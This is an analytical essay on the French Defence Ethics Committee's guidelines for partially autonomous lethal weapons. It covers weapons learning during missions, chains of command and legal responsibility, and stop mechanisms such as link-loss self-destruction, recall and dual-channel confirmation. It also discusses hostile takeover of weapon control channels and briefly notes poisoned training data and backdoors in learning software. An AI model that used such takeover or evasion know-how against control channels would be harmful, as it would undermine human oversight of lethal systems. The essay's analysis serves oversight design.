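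The English version of G7 applies "in any urgent operational situation". Read strictly, this requires an alert in every emergency, whether or not the framework has to change, and it allows someone to argue that an extreme emergency is different. In French, the Comité d'éthique de la défense wrote *quelle que soit l'urgence* ("however urgent the situation"), so urgency never excuses the machine's designers or users from getting an officer's approval. The French is the better rule, because the pressure to bypass an officer is strongest when there is least time to ask one.

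Consent must be explicit, so if the duty officer doesn't answer, the old framework stays in force and the swarm lets the truck pass. The Committee makes no exception for saving soldiers' lives. It accepts, in effect, that a PALWS will sometimes fail to stop an attack it could have stopped, though the guards at the gate can still act under their own orders. The officer may also not have enough time to judge the truck properly.

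G7 appears twice in the document, with slightly different French wording. The version after paragraph 117 refers to a new framework *prévu* for the weapon, meaning planned or provided for it. This suggests a practical solution. A commander could prepare a second framework covering vehicles before nightfall, and the duty officer would then have to approve only the switch.

The same idea can also make the rule ineffective. The commander could write both frameworks into a single order, under which the swarm starts attacking vehicles as soon as one leaves the road at speed. Formally, this would be one framework with a condition, so the swarm would never depart from it, nobody would need to validate anything, and G7 would not apply. The commander would have made his assessment four hours before the truck appeared. The wording of G6 doesn't prevent this, so preventing it depends on the quality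 of his assessment when he wrote the order.

### Changes that command may not make alone

Whether the duty officer may approve an attack on the truck depends on whether doing so changes only the mission or also the weapon's field of employment, which is the range of uses for which it has been qualified. In G18, the Defence Ethics Committee accepts that command may legitimately modify a mission, but requires a regulated technical and operational process for changing the field of employment.

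If the swarm is qualified only against small drones, the commander can move the patrol to the eastern fence, keep it in the air until eight or tell it to hold fire until drones come closer. These orders change the mission within the existing field of employment, but sending the swarm against a truck would change the field itself. Trials against small drones don't test whether the software can tell a truck bomb from an ambulance, or what its explosive charges do to people near a vehicle.

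If the qualification did cover vehicles, and the commander had only left them out of that night's orders, the duty officer could add them at once. The truck, the weapon and the danger would be the same, but someone would already have demonstrated that the weapon could do the job.

So the chain of command has final authority over the machine, but that does not let an officer in the field make the final decision about what it is for. This limit on commanders is easy to miss because most of the guidelines on use strengthen their authority. The Committee does not discuss what happens when G7 and G18 conflict. Nothing in G7 suspends G18, however, so the better view is that an officer can validate a new framework in an emergency only within the existing field of employment, though a commander under attack may disagree.

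### One weapon tasking another

The base may also have an armed ground robot near the gate. If the swarm's software can't attack the truck, it might send the robot instead. G8 is meant to prevent this. Under it, a PALWS should not be able to assign another PALWS a mission that departs from the initial framework unless the chain of command has validated it.

Weapons may therefore task one another inside the framework, and a swarm could hardly work otherwise. For example, when one drone spots an intruder, the software sends whichever drone is closest. Every task must fit the "initial" framework. If each task only had to stay close to the previous one, a series of small extensions could end far from what the commander ordered.

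It is less clear which framework applies when two weapons have different ones. The robot's orders might allow it to stop vehicles at the gate, while the swarm's do not. G8 is presumably meant to keep a weapon from doing through another what it may not do itself, so the swarm should be allowed to pass on the truck's position but not to order the attack. The English version of the opinion requires "prior" validation. The French version omits that word, but approval after the shot would be useless, so the two versions probably mean the same thing.

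G8 has a larger gap, because it covers only the assignment of missions. In paragraph 118, the Committee says that learning software may be able to change another PALWS's rules during a mission. If one drone loosened another's criteria for recognising a hostile drone, it would not be assigning a mission, but the second drone might then fire at something it would not have fired at before.

### Learning during a mission

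Machine learning finds statistical patterns in data and uses them to make predictions. Engineers usually train such software before it enters service, but it can keep learning while in use. The Defence Ethics Committee warns in paragraph 87 that, without control over what it learns, a weapon may behave in unexpected ways outside its intended framework. The committee adds in paragraph 88 that new abilities could create a mismatch between what the weapon can do, how command intends to use it and what soldiers have been trained for.

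The opinion then treats learning during a mission in three different ways. In paragraph 118, the Committee accepts software that changes its own rules during a mission, adding only that the chain of command prevails. In paragraph 119, it prefers learning off-line, away from the mission, so that people keep control over the data and over changes to the system. G9, the guideline that readers will apply, calls only for a clear specification of the conditions under which a weapon may learn during a mission and use the results to compute new tasks. A complete ban on such learning would satisfy G9, as would a very permissive list of conditions, and the Committee does not say who should set the conditions.

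The French wording is softer on the preference for off-line learning. According to the Comité d'éthique de la défense, certain technical principles recommend *plutôt* ("rather") that additional learning take place later. In paragraph 118, the rules that the software can modify are those "assigned" to the weapon (*les règles qui leur sont assignées*), which could include rules of engagement. But command assigns rules of engagement as part of the employment framework, and under G6 a PALWS must not be able to depart from that framework on its own. Paragraph 118 therefore contradicts G6 unless learning can affect only lesser rules, such as how a drone approaches its target.

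Jeangène Vilmer, who sat on the Committee, summarises the rule more strictly than the text states it. In his version, a PALWS should not be able to change the rules of its mission, and what it learns during a mission should not be used to program new tasks without human involvement. That would be a good rule, and it may well be what members had in mind, but the wording of G9 does not require designers to follow it.

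A weapon that learns during a mission still fits the wording of the definition of a PALWS, as long as it stays inside its framework. For example, nobody is likely to object if the swarm learns during the night that attacking drones tend to swerve left and adjusts its flight path.

A second kind of learning is more troubling, because a written limit restrains a weapon only as long as the software applies the wording in the same way. Suppose that after several attacks the software changes how it identifies small drones from sensor data, and now includes light aircraft in that category. The framework still specifies "small drones", and no formal rule has changed. But the swarm will now shoot at light aircraft it would have left alone at ten o'clock, when the commander assessed the situation and accepted responsibility for what the swarm might do.

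This kind of learning also undermines the other half of the definition, which requires safeguards against failure. The Committee says that confidence in a system depends on qualification, certification and the assurance that it does only what its makers designed it to do. Engineers who test the swarm in March can't give that assurance about software that rewrites part of itself in June. Learning during a mission therefore meets the framework requirement but not the safeguards requirement, unless something confines it to harmless functions. For that reason, the Committee should have made the preference in paragraph 119 the guideline.

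The Committee came closer to this in a later opinion, *Avis sur l'usage des technologies d'intelligence artificielle par les forces armées* (dated 12 February 2025 in an Assemblée nationale amendment). Its seventh principle limits systems that use artificial intelligence to defined uses for which they have been tested, verified and validated, and calls for new checks as the systems evolve. The principle doesn't forbid learning in combat, but it would be hard to recheck a swarm between two attacks on the same night.

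### Which level of command decides

G5, G7 and G8 all refer to "the chain of command". For the swarm, that could mean a sergeant at a console, the duty officer, the base commander or someone at a headquarters in another country. These people have different information and will not always agree.

The Defence Ethics Committee holds that subsidiarity, the principle that a superior leaves decisions to the lowest level able to take them well, still applies to PALWS (paragraph 116). It sees a tension here, because higher levels may want closer control over such technically complex weapons. It proposes that command keep defining the degree of control for each piece of equipment and each context, as it does for existing weapons.

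This is reasonable as far as it goes, since a swarm over a quiet base and a missile battery near a border don't need the same arrangement. But it means that command decides which part of command decides. The opinion leaves several practical matters to doctrine or to the orders for each operation:

- whether the sergeant may cancel the mission without asking anyone;
- whether the officer who widens a framework must hold at least the rank of the one who set it;
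- which order prevails if headquarters cancels and the base commander, with drones overhead, wants to continue.

The orders for an operation are the natural place to settle who sets, changes and cancels a mission. According to paragraph 108, each operation order sets out the chain of responsibility for opening fire. The paragraph doesn't mention one for ceasing fire.

G5 treats changing targets and cancelling as a single power, but there are good reasons to separate them. Extending the targets by mistake can kill people who should never have been included, while an officer can often reverse a mistaken cancellation by sending the drones up again. This suggests reserving the power to extend them for fairly senior officers and letting anyone who sees something going wrong stop the weapon. A sergeant who panicked during an attack could then leave the base undefended, but requiring him to telephone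 a colonel before stopping the swarm would be worse.

In its 2025 opinion, the Comité d'éthique de la défense returns to the subject but does not specify which level of command should decide. It says that a human should decide at the right level and the right moment, and report to the higher authority. Where appropriate, the technology should also let commanders and the people they delegate to vary how automated certain functions are. The reporting requirement is useful because it allows the sergeant to act first but still requires him to explain his decision afterwards.

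### Responsibility after a mistake

If a swarm shoots down a light aircraft whose pilot has lost his way, nobody has decided to fire at that particular aircraft, so investigators have to work back through earlier decisions. The Defence Ethics Committee discusses this type of case in paragraphs 90 to 92, using the Phalanx gun as its example.

Under Principle P2, humans are responsible for the design, deployment and use of decision-making autonomy in lethal weapons, whether or not anyone calls the weapon autonomous. In paragraph 114, the Committee adds that military leaders are accountable for the use of force under the authority of the President and the government.

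In G11, the Committee calls for a formal definition of the chain of responsibility, from the first definition of a weapon through its design, development and qualification to its use. The Committee describes the result as a map of the people involved and what each is responsible for. Most of the questions in paragraph 92 correspond to a document that should already exist when an accident happens.

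| Question about the aircraft | Where investigators could look |
|---|---|
| Who decided to use the swarm in this environment? | The operation order and the employment framework |
| Did the deployment comply with doctrine? | The doctrine for the swarm |
| Did the users know that it might make such an error? | The conditions and limits of use, which doctrine should state under G10 |
| Did anyone document the risk during design? | The design and qualification files |

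The Committee wants the map drawn up without predicting what a court might decide, and the criminal law reprinted in its appendix shows why a conviction would be uncertain. Under the Rome Statute, the treaty of the International Criminal Court, a crime generally requires intent and knowledge, and a mistake of fact excludes responsibility if it removes that intent and knowledge. A commander who sincerely believed that the swarm would attack only drones would have a strong defence. The Statute also holds commanders responsible for crimes by forces under their control that they should have known about and failed to prevent. But if a PALWS is a thing, as the Committee maintains, it cannot commit crimes, so this rule would make the commander responsible only for crimes committed by the people under him.

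French law may offer more. Under Article 121-3 of the Penal Code, people who helped create the situation that led to the damage can be liable for certain negligence offences, for example if their misconduct exposed others to a particularly serious risk of which they "must have been aware". For the commander, that awareness depends largely on what the designers wrote down and what the doctrine contained. If no one recorded that the software confuses light aircraft with drones, he can plausibly say that he didn't know, and the inquiry turns to the engineers and their employers. The code allows companies to be prosecuted, but not the State. G10 and G11 may therefore well decide whether P2 has any effect.

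Jeangène Vilmer thinks establishing responsibility will be "difficult but not impossible". He relies on the law professor Marco Sassòli, who argued in 2014 that autonomy in a weapon doesn't break the causal chain between people and results, and he notes that the same problem arises when an aircraft crashes on autopilot or a self-driving car has an accident. Sassòli's point about causation is sound, but it shows only that investigators can trace the shot back to people, and there may be twenty of them, each with a share too small to blame. The comparison with cars is weaker and hard to reconcile with P1. After a car crash, an insurer can compensate the victims even if no one was at fault, but compensation doesn't settle who answers for a killing in the name of the State, which is the subject of P2.

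In its 2025 opinion, the Committee extends the list of people involved. It asks for clear definitions of the responsibilities of manufacturers, programmers, users, supervisors, decision-makers and annotators, who label the data from which software learns. If an annotator had labelled pictures of light aircraft as drones, the error that killed the pilot might have begun with those labels, years before the commander set his framework.

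## Technical means of stopping a weapon

An officer with the authority to cancel a mission also needs a weapon that can receive the order and carry it out. If the duty officer at the base tells the swarm to break off while an enemy is jamming his radio, the drones fly on. The Defence Ethics Committee deals with this problem in paragraphs 132 and 133 and in guideline G17. For cases in which a human has to take control of a partially autonomous weapon (PALWS), it suggests five means:

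- self-destruction if the weapon loses contact with command;
- constant communication between weapon and command;
- geographical tracking of the machine, or of all the machines in a group;
- a device for aborting the manoeuvre in progress, by interrupting it or bringing the weapon back to base;
- organisational methods, such as an order confirmed by two different means.

### How firmly the Committee asks for an off switch

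Under the English version of G17, mechanisms should keep the use of a PALWS under human control, "including emergency deactivation systems if necessary". In the French version, the Comité d'éthique de la défense wrote *si c'est opportun*, roughly "if it is advisable", rather than "if necessary".

The two conditions can lead to different results. Suppose a navy can stop an armed underwater drone only by sending loud acoustic signals to a receiver on board, but objects that the signals would reveal the ship that sends them. If human control is impossible without the receiver, then the receiver is necessary, and under the English wording the drone should have one. Under the French wording, the navy could argue that fitting it is still not advisable. In both languages, the condition applies only to emergency deactivation, so a ministry that omits it still has to keep human control some other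 way.

Paragraph 132 is similarly hedged. The Committee attaches "major importance" to a device that would disable the weapon after an incident, but calls it "merely one solution" among organisational and technical safeguards. The English version then requires solid grounds for choosing "such a device", which reads as if only the type of device were undecided. The French refers to *cet éventuel dispositif* ("this possible device"), so the weapon may not have one at all. The French also requires a decision on solid grounds *à chaque fois* ("each time"), which the English omits. The ministry may therefore leave a weapon without such a device, but only after considering that particular weapon.

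The five means in paragraph 133 are examples. The French text introduces them with *pourront notamment consister en* ("may in particular consist of"), and the English with "means such as". People who have to intervene must be able to do so, according to the French text (*il faut*), while the English uses the weaker "should".

Jeangène Vilmer again summarises the opinion more strictly than it is worded. He writes that mechanisms such as emergency deactivation or self-destruction "should be implemented" in case of a communication loss, along with a device for aborting a mission. He leaves out the condition in G17. He also links deactivation to the loss of communication, whereas paragraph 132 concerns any incident, and a weapon can malfunction while its radio still works.

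There is a reasonable case for some flexibility. An interceptor that flies for four seconds would gain little from an off switch, because nobody could use it in time. A ship's crew can't recall the shells that a Phalanx gun has fired, but they can turn off the gun, which is the part that selects targets. A munition that circles for hours is different, because G5 gives command the exclusive power to cancel its mission, and command could not use that power without a means of stopping the munition. A stop device should count as *opportun* for any weapon that stays in action long enough for an officer to change his mind.

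### Which of the five means stop a weapon

In guidance on space launches (Federal Register, 2025), the US Federal Aviation Administration divides a flight safety system into two main parts. A termination system ends the flight, while a tracking and telemetry system supplies data on the rocket's position and condition. This division is also useful for the Committee's list, which mixes devices that stop a weapon with aids to stopping it.

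| Means | Effect on the weapon | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Self-destruction on link loss | Stops it without an order | A reliable way to detect the loss, and a safe place for wreckage |
| Constant communication | None; carries orders and reports | A radio or other link that survives interference |
| Geographical tracking | None; shows where the weapon is | Trustworthy position data, and a link to send them |
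| Interruption or recall | Stops it or turns it back on an order | A link, room to manoeuvre and, for a return, fuel and navigation |
| Confirmation by two means | None; filters orders | Two working channels |

A ministry could adopt constant communication, tracking and double confirmation, which make up most of the list in paragraph 133, and still have a weapon that nobody could stop. Whether the ministry had satisfied G17 would depend on the meaning of "control", which the Committee doesn't define.

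Self-destruction when the link is lost does stop the weapon, but it fits poorly in a paragraph about enabling humans to intervene, because it operates when they can't.

### Self-destruction when the link fails

A link-loss device works much like the dead man's handle on a train. The control station sends a signal at regular intervals, and each signal resets a timer in the weapon. If the timer runs out, the weapon performs an action that its designers or commander chose in advance.

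The idea is more than a century old. The 1907 Hague Convention on submarine mines forbids unanchored contact mines unless they become harmless within an hour after the person who laid them loses control of them. A mine doesn't necessarily have to blow up to meet this requirement.

An explosion is also only one option in aviation. Test ranges in the United States share a standard for flight termination systems, the Range Commanders Council's *FTS Commonality*. The 2025 edition requires termination to disable any engine that could carry the vehicle to a protected area. It notes that, for aircraft, moving the control surfaces so that the vehicle falls out of controlled flight may be preferable to explosives. Termination must be irrevocable once it begins, and the debris must not endanger any protected area, even in the worst wind conditions.

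The requirement about debris is much easier to meet on a test range, where safety officers know in advance which areas to protect. If one of the swarm's drones loses contact and destroys itself above the village south of the base, fragments and explosives may fall on the people the commander meant to spare. A sensible device would account for the weapon's location, perhaps disarming the warhead before bringing the drone down in an empty field.

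An enemy can also exploit self-destruction. If drones destroy themselves whenever they lose contact, an attacker can destroy a whole swarm by jamming it. This is probably the best military argument against making self-destruct devices compulsory, and it applies most strongly to weapons that defend a base, since a competent attacker would start by jamming them.

A weapon's destruct system can also be triggered by accident. NASA's *Inadvertent Activation of a Flight Termination System on an Army Owned Missile* (2001) describes the loss of a test missile launched from Kodiak, Alaska. About 55 seconds into the flight, controllers tried to transfer control of its destruct receiver from a ground transmitter to one on an aircraft. During the transfer, an unintended destruct action ended the flight. This happened during a planned test with no enemy involved. In combat, a long-range weapon might pass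 between control stations several times in one mission.

The opposite failure, in which the weapon doesn't stop when it should, is likely if the stop device runs on the computer that has malfunctioned. ArduPilot's *Advanced Failsafe Configuration*, from the manual for an open-source drone autopilot, describes a partial remedy. When the user enables the termination system, a second processor ends the flight if it loses contact with the main one, for example because the flight software has crashed. The Committee should have asked for a stop device that doesn't depend on the weapon's main computer or software, but it did not.

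### How far a weapon travels before the timer acts

The Committee adds that self-destruction must suit the weapon's "speed and environment". Speed matters because the distance a weapon covers before a link-loss timer runs out is its speed multiplied by the length of the timer. The table compares a slow munition, flying at 50 metres per second (180 km/h), with a fast one at 300 metres per second, a little below the speed of sound.

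| Timer | Distance at 50 m/s | Distance at 300 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| 2 seconds | 100 m | 600 m |
| 10 seconds | 500 m | 3 km |
| 60 seconds | 3 km | 18 km |

The swarm may operate within two kilometres of the base's fence. A drone that left the fence at 50 metres per second and flew straight outwards would be one kilometre beyond that limit when a one-minute timer ran out. With a ten-second timer, it would still be inside the limit. The fast munition would pass the limit in less than seven seconds, so it would need a much shorter timer for the same protection.

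These distances are worst cases, because a drone whose navigation still works will turn back at the edge of its zone even without a radio link. The distances matter most when something else has failed along with the link, or when an officer has just learned that people have entered the zone since he gave the order.

Short timers can make drones destroy themselves needlessly, because radio links often drop out briefly for harmless reasons. Suppose a drone's link fails at random for more than two seconds once an hour on average, and for more than a minute once every 100 hours. Over an eight-hour night, a drone with a two-second timer would almost certainly destroy itself. With a one-minute timer, the chance would be about 8 per cent, and a swarm of thirty would lose two or three drones a night on average.

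Civilian engineers handle this with two delays. PX4's *Safety (Failsafe) Configuration*, the manual for another open-source autopilot, recommends a short time limit for detecting the loss of the pilot's signal, because the aircraft follows his last stick position until the loss is detected. The drone then holds its position by default, or circles if it has fixed wings, while it waits for contact to resume. Users on long flights may lengthen this second delay so that brief interruptions don't trigger a stronger response. A weapon could likewise stop attacking after two seconds and wait a minute before doing anything that command can't reverse.

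The environment affects how long the timer should be and what the weapon should do when it runs out. A ground robot moving at two metres per second travels only 120 metres in a minute and can stop where it is, but an aircraft has to come down somewhere. An underwater drone may be out of radio contact for hours because seawater blocks most radio signals, so a timer measured in seconds would destroy it as soon as it dived. A one-hour timer would let it travel 7.2 kilometres at two metres per second.

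### The joint staff's rule for a lost link

By contrast, the CICDE, the joint doctrine centre whose scale of autonomy the Defence Ethics Committee reproduces, requires a semi-autonomous system that unintentionally loses its link to comply strictly with the last mission framework that command sent. That framework may include returning, or standing by until the link is restored.

The French text is clearer about when the stand-by begins, which is *dès l'accomplissement de la mission* (as soon as the mission is complete). The swarm could therefore lose contact at ten past ten and keep shooting down drones until six in the morning, provided that every target fitted the commander's orders. Under the CICDE's approach, the swarm continues its mission unchanged after losing the link, whereas the Committee's self-destruct device would end the mission.

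The two approaches can be reconciled. The CICDE writes that the framework "may include" a return or a stand-by, so the list seems open, and a commander could add self-destruction to it. Self-destruction would then be part of the weapon's last orders. But a device that destroyed the weapon regardless of its orders would break the CICDE's rule.

Each approach suits a different type of mission. The swarm is meant to stop an attack that may well begin with jamming, so it makes sense for it to continue after losing contact. But if a munition is searching a valley for missile launchers and refugees enter an hour after it loses contact, the officer may know about them and have no way to send the munition that information. The longer the munition is out of contact, the less his original assessment justifies an attack.

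A better order for the munition would let it keep flying after a link loss but forbid it to begin any new attack. Command would keep the weapon and lose only the shots it could no longer supervise. Neither paragraph 133 nor the CICDE's definition mentions or rules out this possibility. The Committee's appendix lists questions for the legal review, including how a system should behave if communication breaks down, so designers at least have to give an answer for each weapon.

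The CICDE accepts that a mission may require the weapon to operate without a link, possibly until the mission ends, for stealth or because it passes from one environment to another, such as from air to water. The English version obscures this by referring to "a breakdown or voluntary interruption", where the Comité d'éthique de la défense wrote *une absence ou une interruption volontaire*. The French passage concerns planned periods without a link, and a separate rule covers accidents.

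Planned silence complicates the use of a self-destruct timer. If command suspends the timer during the silence, a real loss of control goes unnoticed, but if the timer runs, it destroys a weapon that is operating as ordered. As a possible compromise, the weapon could stay silent for a fixed period, such as two hours, then check for a signal and abandon the mission if it received none.

### Constant communication

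Constant communication lets command receive reports, change the framework and send a stop order at any moment. But it is also the means that conflicts most with the CICDE's acceptance of planned silence and with the reasons for building a PALWS. An army wants weapons that can act on their own partly because it can't count on reaching them.

Distance alone can break the link. Ground-based telemetry for flight tests typically becomes less reliable beyond the radio horizon, which lies 40 to 60 kilometres away. The slow munition would reach 60 kilometres in 20 minutes and the fast one in 200 seconds. Satellites and relay aircraft extend the range, but they add delay, cost and more equipment that can fail.

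A jammer deliberately blocks communication with a weapon by transmitting noise on the weapon's frequencies, so that its receiver can't pick out the real signal. In Ukraine, jamming has encouraged both sides to use drones that unreel a fibre-optic cable behind them, and drones whose software can follow a target after the radio fails. The cable preserves human control, but it limits the drone's range and can snap. The software removes the need for human control during the last part of the flight. An army under heavy jamming may therefore want more autonomy in its weapons when its commanders are least able to supervise them.

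A stop order takes far less data to send than live video. Engineers can give it a separate, slow channel that spreads a few bits over a wide band of frequencies, which makes it harder to jam than a video link. Recommending such a channel would have been more realistic than the Committee's call for constant communication. The opinion does not specify how long an interruption may last before communication no longer counts as constant, or whether the weapon must send anything back.

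The opinion does not cover remotely operated weapons, although armies have learned the most about lost communication links from them. The CICDE notes that these weapons may return to base automatically when communication breaks down. This is a milder response than self-destruction, and partially autonomous weapons could be built to do the same.

### Geographical tracking

Tracking helps command decide whether to intervene. If a drone drifts towards a village, command can see it on a screen, and if the drone disappears from the screen, command knows that something is wrong. American launch safety crews also use tracking to decide whether to destroy a rocket, and the Code of Federal Regulations (2012) requires a tracking system that gives them data on the vehicle's position and status.

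The Committee also saw tracking as a way to find unexploded weapons. In a footnote to the item on tracking, it observes that armed forces still search for underwater mines and regularly uncover shells from the world wars, because nobody tracked such objects in the first half of the 20th century. If a drone lands unexploded in a field, engineers can use tracking to find it after the mission, even if nobody could stop it during the mission.

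Tracking involves both the weapon's estimate of its own position and command's information about where the weapon is. The English text of the legal questions blurs this distinction. It gives "loss of tracking signal" as a reason for emergency procedures, while the French has *sans signal de géopositionnement*, meaning that the weapon no longer receives a positioning signal such as GPS. A weapon in that state may still be reporting an incorrect position to command.

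False positioning signals are worse than missing ones. If an enemy transmits signals that imitate GPS, the drone may calculate that it is inside its zone when it has already left, and command will see the same wrong position on screen. Checking the position against a second source, such as radar or camera images matched to a stored map, reduces the danger.

Position data can also trigger a stop without any radio link. The manufacturer's account in Seapower's *General Atomics Demonstrates Autonomous Flight Termination Units* describes a unit on board a missile that compares the flight with a profile set before launch and orders the missile's destruction if it breaks the limits. Two units can be paired so that the flight continues if one fails. A similar device could enforce the limits of space and time in a PALWS's employment framework even under jamming. It could not protect the refugees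 in the valley, because the munition would still be within those limits.

### Interruption and recall

The fourth means comes closest to an ordinary stop button. The English text gives "return to base" and "interruption" as examples, but for the first the French has *rappel à la base* (recall to base). A recall suggests that somebody gives an order, while a return could also be automatic. Since paragraph 133 concerns human intervention, the French is probably more accurate.

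The PX4 autopilot can stop a drone's mission in several ways. In increasing order of severity, the drone can hold its position, return, land, switch off its motors or terminate the flight. If two faults trigger different responses, the autopilot takes the more severe one. The manual describes termination at the edge of a permitted zone as inherently dangerous, and the software disables this use by default. PX4's *Flight Termination Configuration* states that either an onboard safety check or a command from the ground can trigger termination, after which the drone may release a parachute. The same equipment could therefore carry out both self-destruction on link loss and an officer's emergency order.

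A recall depends on more than a radio link because, according to the PX4 manual, the autopilot needs a valid position to fly home. Without one it tries to land, and if it has no position estimate at all it descends. Jamming can remove the radio link and the GPS signal together, so a weapon may lose contact and the ability to return at the same time. If an armed drone descends over enemy territory, it also leaves the enemy a warhead and a copy of its software.

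The drone also needs enough power to get home. PX4 can calculate when the remaining battery life is just enough for the return journey and turn the drone back at that point. But according to the manual, this function never activates without an estimate of remaining flight time, and the user gets no warning. On some drones the estimate is missing because nobody has entered the battery's capacity. A soldier could therefore wrongly believe that a weapon had this protection.

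Some munitions cannot return because they carry fuel only for a one-way flight and have no landing gear. Bringing one back with a live warhead would also endanger soldiers. Interrupting an attack may therefore mean cancelling the dive and having the munition circle until it runs out of fuel and crashes in an empty area.

A weapon also needs room to stop. In PX4, the nominal braking distance for drones that hover is the speed squared divided by twice the deceleration. A drone at 15 metres per second that slows by 3 metres per second every second needs 37.5 metres, and at twice the speed it needs 150. Fixed-wing aircraft have to turn instead, and at a 45-degree bank the turn radius is about 255 metres at 50 metres per second but more than nine kilometres at 300. A missile can turn much more tightly, but its turn radius still grows with the square of its speed.

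This is another reason to adapt the device to speed. In the autopilot's development version, a drone can hold at an inner boundary and terminate only if it still crosses the outer one. The manual advises leaving enough space between the two for the drone to stop or turn around. The swarm's commander could apply the same idea to the village by making the drones turn back well before the first houses.

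### Orders confirmed by two means

The Committee's last example is an order "confirmed by two different means". An officer might send an order by radio and confirm it by satellite. The text doesn't require a second person, so the measure guards mainly against a faulty or forged message. It does less against an officer's bad judgement, since he could send the same mistaken order by both means.

It is unclear whether paragraph 133 is meant to apply to stop orders. It concerns human intervention to take control of a weapon, so read literally, it covers them. But confirming an order over a second channel takes time, and an officer who wants to stop a drone over a village has very little, especially when combat is fast. Jamming adds to the problem because the second channel may be down.

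Suppose that each of two channels has a 90 per cent chance of carrying an order through jamming, and that they fail independently. A stop order reaches the weapon 99 per cent of the time if either channel is enough, but only 81 per cent of the time if both have to deliver it. Requiring both channels does, however, reduce the risk of false orders. If each channel has a 1 per cent chance of producing a false order, the weapon will accept one about 2 per cent of the time when one channel is enough, but only 0.01 per cent of the time when it needs both.

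Whether an order should need one confirmation or two depends on whether obeying a false order would do more harm than delaying a real one. A false order to attack can kill people, so a second confirmation is worth the delay. A false order to hold fire usually does less harm and is easy to reverse, so one channel should be enough. Self-destruction falls between the two because it is irreversible but may be urgent. It would be reasonable for the weapon to hold fire immediately on a single message but require a second before destroying itself. The Committee's wording permits this but does not recommend it.

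A stop system can have two receivers without requiring both to confirm a command. NASA slides on flight termination for unmanned aircraft show encrypted commands going to two receivers, with logic that monitors power and signal and issues a fail-safe command after a combined failure. The second receiver is presumably there so that the aircraft can still be stopped if one part breaks. If engineers read "two different means" as requiring both to agree, their stop device could be less reliable than one with a single channel.

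### Hostile takeover

Any channel that lets an officer stop a weapon is one an attacker could also use. The Defence Ethics Committee warns that governments and others are acquiring cyber capabilities that could let them take control of a weapon system or change its targeting functions. It adds that the lack of final human control over opening fire could make this easier. Learning software can also be compromised in other ways, including through poisoned training data and hidden backdoors.

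The Code of Federal Regulations (2008) addresses a simpler form of takeover in launches. When a station switches between transmitters, the signal must not lapse long enough for an unauthorised transmitter to capture the destruct system. The same kind of handover preceded the loss of the missile from Kodiak, so the transfer of a weapon between controllers needs protection against both accidents and intruders.

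The self-destruct timer gives little protection against an intruder who takes over the weapon and keeps sending it signals, because a timer that accepts any signal will keep resetting. The device has to check that each message comes from command, which is one purpose of encryption and authentication. This check fails if the intruder has broken into the command station, because his orders will carry the right credentials.

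The remaining defence is a limit that no remote order can change. If separate hardware locks the swarm's zone and permitted targets before take-off, an intruder can waste or ground the drones but can't send them to the village. The lock would also prevent the duty officer from validating a new framework by radio, which G7 allows, so he would have to land the drones before giving them new targets.

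## Whether people can intervene in time

Even if a stop order can get through jamming, the person supervising a partially autonomous weapon (PALWS) must first notice that something is wrong, work out what it is, decide what to do and send the order. The Defence Ethics Committee doubted that the supervisor would always do so. In paragraphs 96 to 101, it lists reasons why the supervisor may react too late or not at all, several of which follow from the speed that makes such weapons attractive.

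### The Committee's doubts about the supervisor

The Defence Ethics Committee expects automation to weaken the ways soldiers normally catch errors and to let their attention wander. Soldiers may then trust the machine blindly, which the Committee calls a "legitimization risk". They may also become so dependent on automation that they refuse to take control, or no longer believe they could cope if they did. For example, an officer who has watched the base's swarm defeat forty attacks without his help may well hesitate to take control during the next one.

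The person supervising the weapon may wrongly predict its next action if he has too little information or too much. With too little, he has to guess what the weapon is doing. With too much, he may focus on one part of the screen or notice only what confirms what he already believes. The Committee warns that wrong predictions can have serious consequences.

A supervisor who can react fast enough might still not care enough to intervene. The Committee doubts that soldiers who have no part in certain decisions, or can no longer make them, will fully understand what the system is doing. They may also feel less involved in opening fire, and the Committee fears detachment and a "loss of humanity" in combat.

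The Committee says briefly that faster fighting could make the "rise to extremes" easier. The phrase goes back to the Prussian theorist Clausewitz, who described how each side's effort in war drives the other to do more. The Committee doesn't explain how autonomy would cause this. Dominique Lambert of the University of Namur suggests a mechanism in his paper for CREC, which does not represent the army's official position. When many machines interact without direct supervision, positive feedback can amplify a small disturbance that a stable system would have damped. For example, if two hostile drone swarms have orders to return fire, one drone's mistaken shot could start a battle within seconds that no commander chose, even though both swarms respond as ordered.

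The English version of paragraph 99 ends by mentioning a risk of "excessive use of technology in warfare". The Comité d'éthique de la défense wrote *escalade technique*, or technical escalation, which is closer to Lambert's concern because escalation, unlike excessive use, requires an opponent who reacts.

The committee says in paragraph 100 that political leaders and commanders may be tempted to use a PALWS where its use is not fully justified, because it puts no soldier's life at risk. A stop device does not address this temptation, since the weapon would be doing what they sent it to do.

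### Why a human is not a last resort

The Committee writes that humans "must not be considered as a last resort" for taking control "in any situation", or whenever the automated functions "don't know what to do". It reasons that if some decisions remain human, people must actually be able to make them.

The English wording could mean that nobody should ever act as a last resort. The French wording is *dans n'importe quelle situation*, which here means "in just any situation", so the committee is objecting to treating a person as the remedy for everything the designers left unsolved. The French fits the rest of the opinion better, because in paragraphs 132 and 133 the committee expects soldiers to take control when necessary.

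SDQuébec's press digest *De nouvelles règles éthiques pour encadrer les armes autonomes* (2021), dated the same day, states that PALWS differ from fully autonomous weapons (LAWS) because they allow humans to take back control *en ultime recours*, as a last resort. This gives nearly the opposite impression from the Committee's opinion, which used almost the same words, *le recours ultime*, for the role that a human cannot be expected to fill.

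The Committee's definition of a partially autonomous lethal weapon system (PALWS) does not mention a human taking control as a last resort. If that were the test, an army could give a weapon very wide limits, assign a tired soldier to a stop button and call the weapon partially autonomous. Most of what the Committee's test requires of an army must be done before the weapon fires.

The Committee leaves one difficulty unresolved. A machine is most likely to hand a case over to a person when the case is unusual, and unusual cases are also harder for that person to handle. The swarm should report the truck driving towards the base's gate, for example, but the duty officer may have been looking at something else for an hour. Whether he is exercising control or is merely left to deal with the machine's failure depends on how much he already knows and how many seconds he has.

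### How many seconds there are

The time before an attack arrives is the distance at which the defenders detect it divided by its speed. The Committee gives no detection ranges, so those in the table are illustrative. A range of 30 kilometres is plausible for a missile flying low over the sea, because the Earth's curvature hides a missile 5 metres above the water from a radar 20 metres up until the missile is about 28 kilometres away.

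| Attack | Speed | Detected at | Time to impact | Time per target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One missile at Mach 5 | 1.7 km/s | 30 km | 18 seconds | 18 seconds |
| One slower missile | 300 m/s | 30 km | 100 seconds | 100 seconds |
| Twenty drones together | 30 m/s | 3 km | 100 seconds | 5 seconds |

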